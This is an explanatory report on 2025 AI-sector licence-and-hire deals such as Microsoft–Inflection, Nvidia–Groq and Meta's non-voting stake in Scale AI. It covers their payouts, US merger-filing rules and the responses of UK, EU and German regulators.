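# Large AI acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals of 2025: talent, inference chips and market concentration

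## Ways to take over a start-up's people and technology

In 2025 the largest technology companies spent tens of billions of dollars on the people and technology of artificial intelligence (AI) start-ups, but in most of the biggest deals they did not buy the start-up. Some used a licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders while the start-up stays legally separate. American lawyers usually call this a reverse acquihire. Meta, the owner of Facebook, instead took a large non-voting stake in one company, which gave it part-ownership but no votes on how the company is run. US merger law treats these forms differently. A company that buys another for $1 billion normally has to notify the government and wait, but it generally doesn't have to if it pays the same sum for a licence and hires the same engineers.

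The main deals, with two from 2024 that set the pattern, were these:

| Date | Buyer | Target | Reported price | Legal form | State after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI (chatbots) | $650 million | Licence-and-hire | Separate company under new leaders |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI (chatbots) | About $2.7 billion | Licence-and-hire | Separate company |
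| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI (data labelling) | About $14.3 billion | 49% non-voting stake, plus hiring | Separate company, Meta a part-owner |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf (coding software) | About $2.4 billion | Licence-and-hire | Leaders at Google |
| July 2025 | Cognition | The rest of Windsurf | Undisclosed at the time | Full acquisition | Part of Cognition |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq (inference chips) | $20 billion | Licence-and-hire | Separate company with a cloud service |
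| December 2025 | Meta | Manus (AI agents) | More than $2 billion | Full acquisition | Reversed by August 2026 |

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the very many numbers inside it. Developers do this on large numbers of chips at once, before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. It happens with every question a user asks, so its cost grows with use. Groq designed its chips only for inference.

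Scale AI built its business on supplying data labelling, in which people are paid to write, mark or grade the examples that developers use to train and test models. An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Manus sold an agent for general office tasks, and Windsurf made a code editor with an agent inside it.

### The four forms

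In a full acquisition, the usual kind of deal, the buyer agrees a price with the start-up's board, the shareholders approve it, and the cash goes to them in the order set by the company's charter. The buyer then owns the whole company, including its code and patents, and takes on its debts, leases and any lawsuit over its past conduct. Customers keep their contracts, and staff keep their jobs unless the buyer decides otherwise. A large deal closes slowly because the two companies have to notify the government and wait at least 30 days, or much longer if officials ask for more documents.

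An acquihire is legally an ordinary acquisition, but the buyer's purpose is to get the staff. The buyer often shuts down the product soon afterwards, and customers have to find another supplier. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, from the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, dates the word to about 2005. In those years the target was typically a small company with little or no revenue. *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), from the law firm Torys, describes the older deals as a way of salvaging failed start-ups. Shareholders recovered some of their money and the engineers got jobs. If the price is low enough, the parties don't have to notify the government and can close the deal as soon as the lawyers finish.

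*Competition on the Merits* describes three agreements that replace the purchase in a licence-and-hire deal. The buyer offers the departing team pay that rewards them for staying with the buyer. The start-up grants a non-exclusive licence, which lets the buyer use technology that the start-up may also license to others. The start-up also promises not to sue the buyer for poaching its staff. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise, according to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026). The cash goes to the start-up, and its board decides how much to pass on to shareholders. The shareholders still own the start-up, but the people who ran it have left.

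After a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up's customers still have a supplier, though it may be about to change its business. The buyer hires only some of the staff. Fridman quotes a venture capitalist who said that you have to work out "if I am on Noah's Ark or am I on the Titanic". Because there is no waiting period, the deal can be completed in weeks.

When a buyer takes a large non-voting stake, the cash goes to the company if it issues new shares, or to existing shareholders if they sell theirs. Cash that goes to the company can be spent or paid out. The buyer gets a claim on future profits and on the proceeds of any later sale, while the voting shareholders keep formal control. Customers' contracts do not change, but a customer that competes with the new part-owner may want to leave. Most staff stay, except any the buyer hires under a parallel agreement, and that hiring can be the main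 purpose of the deal. This type of deal can also close in weeks.

### Where $1 billion goes

The form of a deal changes who gets paid. Suppose a start-up's investors have put in $500 million and hold 40% of the shares. The founders hold 30%, all vested, so they keep the shares even if they leave. Employees hold the other 30%, half of it vested, and anyone who leaves loses their unvested shares. The investors' shares carry a liquidation preference. In a sale, the investors can either take back their $500 million before anyone else gets anything, or give up that right and take 40% of the price like ordinary shareholders. This example leaves out taxes and fees.

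Suppose a buyer pays $1 billion for the whole company. The investors' 40% would be worth $400 million, so they take their $500 million instead. They would choose the percentage only at a price above $1.25 billion. The founders and employees divide the other $500 million in proportion to their shares. The founders get $250 million, and the employees get $125 million for their vested shares and $125 million for their unvested shares. The buyer normally pays for the unvested shares over time, as the employees continue working.

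Suppose the buyer instead pays the same $1 billion to the start-up for a licence and a promise not to sue, and hires the founders and a third of the staff. Nobody sells any shares. Whether the licence triggers the liquidation preference depends on the wording of the charter, and the board has to decide what to pay out. If the board keeps $200 million to run what remains of the company and distributes $800 million in the same order as in a sale, counting only vested shares, the investors again take $500 million. The founders, with 30 of the 45 vested percentage points, get $200 million, and the employees get $100 million for their 15.

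| Recipient | Full purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $500 million | $500 million |
| Founders | $250 million | $200 million, plus new pay from the buyer |
| Employees, vested shares | $125 million | $100 million |
| Employees, unvested shares | $125 million, over time | Nothing now |
| Left in the start-up | None | $200 million |

The founders' new pay comes on top of the $1 billion and may well exceed the $50 million they gave up. Employees who move with them lose their unvested shares but can bargain for shares in the buyer. Those who stay keep earning shares in a company that has $200 million in the bank but has lost its founders. A less generous board could repay the investors and keep the other $500 million in the company, in which case even employees with vested shares would receive nothing for the time being.

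Actual results vary about as much. Fridman writes that employees outside the deal often see their equity wiped out. Among investors, she writes, Accel, an early backer of Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion from Meta's investment, while the backers of Adept, a start-up whose founders left for Amazon in 2024, only got their money back. But the form of the deal does not explain every bad result. If someone had bought the invented company outright for $500 million, the liquidation preference would also have left its founders and employees with nothing.

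### Which deals need notice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce US merger law. Its core is Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The original text covered only purchases of stock, so companies could avoid it by merging or buying assets. Congress extended the law to assets in 1950, as Fridman recounts. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 then added a requirement for advance notice, because officials had found it far harder to separate merged companies than to block a merger.

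Under the HSR provisions in the U.S. Code (2017), nobody may acquire "voting securities or assets" above a certain value until the parties have notified both agencies and, in most cases, waited 30 days. Within that time either agency can demand more documents through a second request, and the companies then usually have to wait until 30 days after they comply. Few deals go much further, but on 2 December 2026 the FTC sued to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, another supplier of work uniforms. Both companies had certified two months earlier that they had answered their second requests, according to *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026).

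The value thresholds rise each year with the size of the economy. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* lists the 2025 figures, and its 2026 notice of the same title lists those for 2026. *FTC Increases HSR Filing Thresholds and Fees* (2025), a memo by the law firm Covington, gives the date the 2025 figures took effect.

| Rule | From 21 February 2025 | From 17 February 2026 |
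|---|---|---|
| No notice needed up to | $126.4 million | $133.9 million |
| Size of the companies irrelevant above | $505.8 million | $535.5 million |
| Between the two, notice needed broadly if one side has sales or assets of | $252.9 million | $267.8 million |
| and the other has | $25.3 million | $26.8 million |

Every 2025 deal in the first table with a reported price was worth more than $505.8 million, so none was too small to require a filing. A buyer might still not have had to file, depending on what it bought.

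Voting shares count towards the threshold. The statute defines them as securities that let the holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion into another kind of share. Shares that can never carry such a vote do not count, so a company can buy a large part of another's equity in that form, at any price, without a filing. Buying convertible shares is also exempt at any value under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* (1978), although converting them later may require notice. The FTC (2025) accepted, in an informal interpretation that its staff revised in September, that shares with only a future and uncertain right to vote may also qualify for this exemption.

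Whether a licence counts as an acquisition under HSR depends on how exclusive it is. The FTC (2007) advised, in response to a question about trademarks, that an exclusive licence that hands over all rights of use counts as a purchase of the asset. If the owner keeps the right to manufacture the product, the licence is no longer exclusive enough to count, according to a letter that summarises later FTC staff advice. A non-exclusive licence is not an asset for HSR purposes, whatever its price, and hiring people is not an acquisition. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes this as the long-standing position of the FTC office that runs the HSR system. This is why Nvidia could pay Groq $20 billion without a filing.

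The main gains from avoiding the merger notification system are time and certainty that the deal will close. The highest filing fee in 2025 was $2.39 million, which is too little to explain why companies would want to avoid the system. Paperwork mattered somewhat more, because a longer notification form applied that year. *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires* (Fortes, 2026) reported that by March 2026 a court had struck down the longer form and the older rules were back during the appeal.

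### The rule against avoidance

Companies may not always be able to avoid a filing by how they structure a deal. Under 16 CFR 801.90, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), officials disregard any device the parties use to avoid the HSR Act and look at the substance of the transaction. In one of the rule's examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores sells them to a single buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is too small to report, but officials would treat the five as one sale.

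A company that fails to make a required filing faces a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, according to the 2025 figures in Covington's memo. That is about $19 million a year, which is small compared with a $20 billion price. Penalties can be higher in large cases. Robinson reports a proposed $250 million penalty for the investment firm KKR over alleged filing violations.

The agencies have seldom used the avoidance rule, and the best-known recent case resembles the hardware stores more than a licence-and-hire deal. In 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share in a medical-equipment business. A company set up for the purpose held the voting shares until Canon had clearance. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each to settle. FTC staff afterwards said the question was whether the benefit behind the structure results from avoiding or delaying the filing,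 according to HSF Kramer.

HSF Kramer argues that licence-and-hire deals should normally pass under the avoidance rule because nobody acts as a front for the buyer, ownership does not shift after clearance, and the start-up can still license its technology to others. The firm acknowledges that a licence may be non-exclusive only in name, as when the start-up dissolves after granting it. Fridman argues in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that a start-up's most valuable assets are its know-how and business information, and that a buyer acquires them by hiring nearly the whole team. If so, these deals are asset purchases that the parties should have reported, and the avoidance rule hardly matters.

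The buyers look more exposed on the FTC staff's question than HSF Kramer suggests. Competition on the Merits defends the deals and rejects the idea that companies use them to escape antitrust review, yet it names early and certain closing as the main business benefit. A good part of that benefit comes from skipping the waiting period. Buyers also have reasons unrelated to filing. Panellists in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* pointed out that the buyer leaves behind the target's liabilities and unwanted parts of the business. If a buyer had both motives, the answer would probably depend on what its executives wrote at the time.

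### Deals that nobody reported

A deal can be unlawful even if the companies skip the filing. The HSR Act provides that neither action nor inaction under it bars a later case, and the agencies can sue after closing. Section 7 has no minimum price. It covers "any part of the stock or share capital" of a company, with no mention of votes, so a non-voting stake that needs no notice can still break the law. It is less clear whether hiring a team and taking a non-exclusive licence counts as acquiring "assets" under Section 7, although *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a senior FTC official said it plainly does.

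The buyer gains an advantage in court by closing the deal before the government challenges it. Before a merger, the government can argue from likely effects. Competition on the Merits explains that once the deal is done, judges tend to want evidence of actual harm. The newsletter adds that there is little to take apart afterwards, since the companies have combined no physical assets. This seems to understate the difficulty of undoing the deal, because a court can order a company to sell a factory but can hardly order engineers to return to their old employer. Harm is hardest to prove when the target was a nascent competitor, a young company with little market share that could have become a serious rival, because nobody can observe what it would have become.

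## 2024 to early 2025: the first licence-and-hire deals and how regulators answered

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, then two years old, set the pattern for later licence-and-hire deals. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection to build a "personal AI for everyone". Its product was Pi, a free chatbot that the company promoted for its emotional intelligence. Pi ran on Inflection's own foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses, which the company trained on a very large cluster of Nvidia chips. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft was already an investor and a lender.

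### Microsoft and Inflection

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that Inflection had 70 employees and that most of them had moved too. According to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), from the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, but only after the company and its shareholders had agreed not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged Inflection's line of credit, removed limits on how the company could spend it, and agreed to lend some of the engineers back for a while because Inflection's new staff needed their help.

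Accounts differ on what the $620 million licence was for. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* described it as a right to sell Inflection's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft told the CMA that it took the licence so that the people it hired could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. It also said it did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. If so, Microsoft paid mostly for protection from a lawsuit and much less for the software.

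Inflection used Microsoft's payment to repay its investors. Those in its first major round were to receive 1.5 times what they had put in, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Both groups kept their shares. Repaying the later round in full would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains that Inflection added cash it still held, so investors were partly getting back their own unspent money. The later investors' 10% gain was modest for a start-up valued at $4 billion, but much better than the likely result if it had failed.

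The $650 million did not include the cost of hiring the staff. Fast Company Middle East quotes a source who put the total, including pay, at more than $1 billion. Suleyman's package included Microsoft shares that vest over ten years.

What remained of Inflection turned to business customers and began offering its latest model to other firms. Sean White became chief executive on the day of the announcement. The company now needed less computing power, and Daily Maverick (2024), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that it was asking its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, for a partial refund. In August 2024 Inflection limited how many messages free users could send to its chatbot, Pi, to reduce the load on the GPU chips that ran it. It also let users export their conversations, making it easier for them to leave.

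### Amazon and Adept, Google and Character.AI

Amazon made a similar deal at the end of June 2024 with Adept, which built agents to automate office work. Adept's chief executive, David Luan, moved to Amazon with four co-founders and other staff. The non-exclusive licence covered Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets, according to an internal Amazon memo printed in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Luan took charge of a new team and an existing Amazon one.

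Amazon did not disclose the price. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, reported that Adept would receive about $25 million and that its investors would get back the $414 million they had put in and still own the company. Adept's investors did worse than Inflection's. If Amazon covered both the $25 million and the repayment to investors, it paid about $440 million before salaries, though Adept may have paid part of that from its own cash, as Inflection did.

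Adept lost most of its staff, though accounts differ on how many. Amazon told GeekWire that about 20 people would stay at Adept, which had around 100 employees according to LinkedIn. Five weeks later, Albergotti wrote that Adept had kept about a third. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that about 66% of employees joined Amazon.

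The employees who stayed at Adept would concentrate on agents for businesses, using the models the company already had. Adept said that building general-purpose models as well as a product would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Its head of engineering, Zach Brock, became chief executive.

In August Google licensed the models of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, and hired its founders. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal article that put the price at $2.7 billion, more than four times what Microsoft paid Inflection. The article presented the sum as the cost of bringing back one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, who had left Google because he thought it too cautious about AI. He returned as a vice-president and one of three leaders of Gemini, Google's main family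 of models.

Character.AI also had far more users than Inflection. In February 2024 it received between 5% and 10% of UK web visits to the 14 chatbots in the CMA's data, behind only ChatGPT and Google's own chatbot, while Inflection's Pi came tenth. The high price may therefore not have been for Shazeer alone. But Google left the chatbot service with Character.AI, which suggests that it wanted the researchers and their models more than the users.

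None of the three start-ups closed when its leaders left. In a 2026 analysis that uses all three as examples, the American Action Forum writes that such a start-up continues independently but "in a much more limited capacity". That fits what Inflection and Adept announced in 2024. Inflection shifted its effort away from the chatbot it was known for, and Adept stopped seeking the money it would have needed for new foundation models.

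### Whether hiring a team can be a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. UK law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a deal can qualify even if the buyer doesn't acquire the legal company. But the buyer must acquire a working business, not just bare assets. For example, a company that rents an office, buys computers and recruits fifty engineers from fifty employers has acquired only bare assets, so this isn't a merger.

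The CMA took its test from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about the ferry company SeaFrance. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have bought piece by piece on the open market. If so, it then asked whether Microsoft gained that extra value because the people and technology had already worked together at Inflection.

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to resign, that no job offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property, and could license them to anyone. The hired staff now worked on Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot. In Microsoft's view, Inflection still controlled its commercial future, and a merger finding would treat ordinary competition for workers as a takeover.

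The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained a team that could start on Microsoft's products at once, with shared know-how, settled priorities and established ways of working. It said Microsoft could not have assembled such a team by hiring people who had not worked together. The CMA considered the form of the contracts irrelevant because the core of the team had moved under an agreement with Inflection that came before the job offers. It also held that a team with the relevant know-how may be an enterprise "even without further assets", and treated the licence as additional support for its case.

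Microsoft and the CMA disagreed mainly over how much Inflection had kept. Microsoft was right that Inflection still owned everything it had owned before, but the CMA answered that AI models soon become obsolete, so the rights to them lose their value unless a capable team keeps developing them. Microsoft cited Inflection's August announcement about Pi as proof that the chatbot's future still lay with Inflection. But the same announcement limited free use of Pi, which supports the CMA's view at least as well. Inflection also needed to borrow back its former engineers, which suggests that they mattered more to the company than its patents.

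The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough. Inflection's UK turnover was too small to qualify, so the CMA relied on another test, under which the two businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product or service. It measured share by web visits to chatbots and found a combined share of 60% to 70%, almost all of it from ChatGPT. The CMA counted ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's because Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, since first investing in it in 2019. Copilot and Pi had at most 5% each, so the deal would have failed this test without ChatGPT. In the same data, Google and Character.AI had a combined share of between 15% and 30%, so it is unclear whether the CMA could have reviewed their deal.

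The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) ended in March 2025 and found that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. This does not necessarily conflict with the Inflection decision, since influence that began in 2019 is not a new merger. But together the two decisions make the Inflection case look unusual, because few buyers have a tie to the market leader like Microsoft's to OpenAI.

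### Why the CMA let the deal stand

The CMA decided that it could review the deal, and cleared it on 4 September 2024. It looked first at consumer chatbots. Pi scored about as well as many rivals on general tests, but its share of visits barely changed in early 2024 while many competitors grew. Rivals told the CMA that Pi's emotional intelligence put little pressure on them and that they could copy it if users came to value it. The CMA also expected Inflection to have serious trouble winning customers and carrying out its plans.

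The CMA then considered the sale of foundation models to businesses, which Inflection had only begun. None of the potential customers who had looked at Inflection's model named a feature that made it more attractive than the alternatives. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition in either market.

Under UK guidelines, the CMA could have objected to the loss of Inflection as an innovator without proof that its future products would have succeeded. By clearing the deal, it judged that Inflection was not an important innovator. That seems reasonable given the evidence about Pi, but it is less certain for the team. In the same decision, the CMA described such a team as the core of any chatbot business, and this one had built a competitive model in about two years. It might have done better with more money or a different product.

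### Brussels and Bonn

The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger. On 18 September 2024, it said that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots (European Commission, 2024). Inflection had announced its change of business on 19 March, the day the deal became public, and the Commission treated the agreements as a lasting change in market structure.

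The European Commission never ruled on whether the deal would harm competition. The deal was too small for automatic review in Brussels or in any member state, so the Commission relied on Article 22 of the EU merger regulation, which lets national authorities refer smaller deals to it. Seven countries did so at its invitation. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot refer a deal that its own law gives it no power to review. That case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina and its purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. All seven countries then withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter one day before its deadline. The Dutch authority, ACM, which was among those that withdrew, wants a new power to examine deals below the Dutch thresholds.

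German law looked better suited to the case because it allows review of a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target has hardly any revenue. The Microsoft deal exceeded that amount, but the target must also have substantial operations in Germany. *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), a press release from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, explains that the authority ended its proceedings in November because Pi had too few German users.

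The Bundeskartellamt nevertheless agreed with London and Brussels on the principle. It held that the hiring and the agreements on finance and intellectual property together amounted to a de facto takeover. Its president, Andreas Mundt, described acquihires as "transferring the competitive potential of a target company to the buyer" and said the office could prohibit such deals if necessary. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025) describes this as a change in the German attitude to hiring staff.

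### The American inquiries

By June 2024 the US FTC was examining whether Microsoft had structured its deal to avoid a required merger filing, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Within weeks of the Adept deal, the agency was also informally asking Amazon for details, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). A letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2024) urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act against any such deals that broke antitrust law.

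The FTC staff report of January 2025 examined three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in an AI developer: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over documents. Its staff found that the investors had gained large stakes or shares of revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted and access to technical and financial information. The developers had to spend much of the money invested on their investors' cloud services.

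The report covers licence-and-hire deals as a related development, mainly in a short passage on talent. One company had written in an internal document that only "a few groups in the world" understood a particular method for training large language models. The staff noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each given the former head of a start-up a senior role. They left open whether the partnerships would concentrate scarce researchers in a few firms, and said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson later became the agency's chair.

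The staff also cited an older FTC study that found 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft did not have to report. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not need a filing for other reasons. In more than three-quarters of the 616 deals, founders and key staff promised not to compete. Large technology companies had therefore been buying start-ups without notifying regulators for years, but the size of the deals was new in 2024.

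### What companies could conclude by early 2025

Licence-and-hire deals took effect quickly. Inflection's former staff had been at Microsoft for more than five months when the CMA became the first authority to reach a decision. Amazon announced in 2022 that it would buy iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, but abandoned the purchase in 2024 after opposition from EU regulators, as *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* recounts. Later in 2024 it used a licence-and-hire deal again, with the robotics company Covariant.

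Investors had also accepted licence-and-hire deals, partly because they had no better option. Inflection and Adept both faced large computing costs with little revenue, and a refund appealed to shareholders who might otherwise have had to invest more. Selling the whole company had also become riskier. The American Action Forum cites research which found that US agencies challenged 14 acquisitions of start-ups between 2020 and 2023, against five between 2011 and 2019, and suggests that companies adopted licence-and-hire deals in response. Fourteen challenges in four years is still few, but founders had to consider what would happen to their company if a sale failed after a year's wait.

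No authority had undone a licence-and-hire deal or fined anyone over one. But the British, EU and German competition authorities had all called Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, and their reasons for stopping might not help the next buyer. Inflection was a weak competitor with few German users, and a court ruling about referrals had ended the Commission's case. The buyer of a start-up with a strong product and many European customers would have had less protection. In the United States, the FTC was still reviewing the Inflection deal in March 2025, a year after it took place.

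## June 2025: Meta's stake in Scale AI

On 12 June 2025 Meta completed its purchase of 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, more than five times the reported price of Google's deal with Character.AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Microsoft had similarly hired Inflection's chief executive, but Inflection had few customers to lose. Scale earned most of its revenue from AI developers, many of them Meta's competitors, and several of these competitors began looking for other suppliers within days.

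### What Scale sold

Wang was a 19-year-old student when he and Lucy Guo started Scale in 2016. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the company hired workers to draw boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs, so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise them. Its customers included General Motors and Toyota. After ChatGPT, language models became the larger market, and Scale claimed to work on every leading model, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

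A language model first learns from an enormous quantity of text, which needs little labelling. The developer then trains it to give useful answers, a stage called post-training, which requires most of the paid human work. Some workers write examples, such as a nurse's good reply to a question about drug doses, and the developer trains the model to produce similar text.

Other workers read two replies to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any reply. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, that chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its replies score higher. Nobody has to read every reply, but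 if the workers choose carelessly, the model learns to favour the wrong replies.

Experts also write tasks for the model to attempt. A physicist might supply a hard problem with its answer or a marking scheme. The model tries the problem many times, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers keep some of these problems out of training and use them as tests.

Expert work costs far more than drawing boxes. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), which carries a Reuters story, put the price of a single annotation at up to $100. Scale recruited and managed its workers, who were paid by the task, through subsidiaries such as Remotasks and Outlier. It charged developers for access to these workers, who ranged from historians to scientists with doctorates.

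A labelling company learns a lot about its customers' plans. Suppose a developer orders 5,000 tax-law problems with marking schemes, for delivery by March. The supplier can infer that the current model is weak on tax, that the developer wants to sell to accountants, and roughly when the next version is due. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that developers also hand over prompts for unreleased models, test sets, product plans and training methods.

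Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, of which Google paid about $150 million, or 17%. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* estimates that Scale's annualized revenue had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. The two figures are compatible if sales grew quickly during the year. Scale forecast revenue of $2 billion for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025).

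### The terms

Reports of the price differ slightly. The Information reported $14.8 billion before the deal was final. *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (Jaiswal, Hu and Cai) gives $14.3 billion, the figure most later accounts use, and calls the deal Meta's second largest, after WhatsApp. Scale said the deal valued it at more than $29 billion, which is consistent with a price of $14.3 billion for 49%. In a May 2024 funding round, investors including Meta had valued Scale at $13.8 billion.

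The cash went to Scale's existing shareholders, who also kept their holdings. They included the investment firms Accel, Index Ventures, Founders Fund and Greenoaks, and current and former employees. If the money was divided in proportion to ownership, a shareholder with 1% of Scale received $143 million, slightly more than that stake had been worth a year earlier, and still had a claim on about 0.5% of the company. By comparison, Inflection's later investors had made a 10% gain.

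In its quarterly report for June 2025, Meta described the purchase as a "non-voting minority" of Scale's equity. It recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in shares, about $500 million less than the reported total. Some of the difference may be pay for the people who moved, since accountants treat payments that depend on future work as a staff cost. Meta spent $15.2 billion on shares in private companies in the first half of 2025, up from $7 million a year earlier.

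Meta also told investors that it had no significant influence over how Scale operates, which allowed it to carry the stake at cost until the value falls or another share sale sets a new price. But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and a board seat is usually a sign of influence. By December 2026 he was Scale's chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). He may hold the position as a founder and not on Meta's behalf, but that would probably not reassure customers much if they were worried about their secrets.

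Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta would hire only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees, whereas Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff. Scale's chief strategy officer, Jason Droege, became its interim chief executive.

### Why 49% and no votes

Meta chose a partial stake to avoid the regulatory risk of a full purchase, according to a CNBC report that The Decoder cites. It had particular reason for caution because the FTC was then asking a federal court to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The shares carried no votes, so Meta also did not need an HSR filing.

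Because Meta's shares were non-voting, they would have escaped a filing even at 60%. Staying below half was probably more useful for Scale's relations with its customers, few of whom would have believed that a company mostly owned by Meta was independent.

The deal was also fast. On 8 June The Decoder was still describing talks about a $10 billion investment, and four days later the companies had finished the deal. A filing would have given officials time to ask Scale's other customers for their views, though the agencies could still sue afterwards.

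### The customers leave

Google was the first customer to pull back from Scale. It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, but in the week of the deal it was already talking to Scale's competitors about taking over the work. Reuters' sources said Google wanted to end all its key contracts with Scale and could do so quickly because of how labelling contracts are written. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's company xAI was looking to leave. According to the sources, several developers were doing so because Meta might learn their research priorities.

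OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that the company would keep using Scale, because "we don't want to ice the ecosystem". But by 19 June a spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said the decision came before Meta's investment. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer and had turned to newer suppliers such as Mercor.

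OpenAI had an interest in making its break with Scale look routine, but Reuters and Forbes had also reported that it began months earlier. Google, too, had been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year. Scale was already gradually losing business from its biggest customers, so the Meta deal made the loss sudden rather than starting it, most clearly at Google.

Droege tried to reassure the remaining customers, writing in an open letter that Scale was "unequivocally, an independent company" and would continue to protect their data. He told Bloomberg that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential access (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). His promise may well have been sincere, but customers had no easy way to check it, and they could get the same work from companies with no such tie to a competitor.

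Customers can easily switch labelling suppliers. Sacra cites an April 2026 company update from Handshake, a competitor of Scale, that describes labelling as a commodity with low switching costs. The customer owns the finished data, and a new supplier needs only instructions and suitable people, many of whom can work for several suppliers. Scale's advantage was its ability to deliver very large volumes, and that was becoming less valuable. Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* explains that developers increasingly want small groups of verified experts, such as doctors who can judge medical answers, and pay less than they used to for bulk work.

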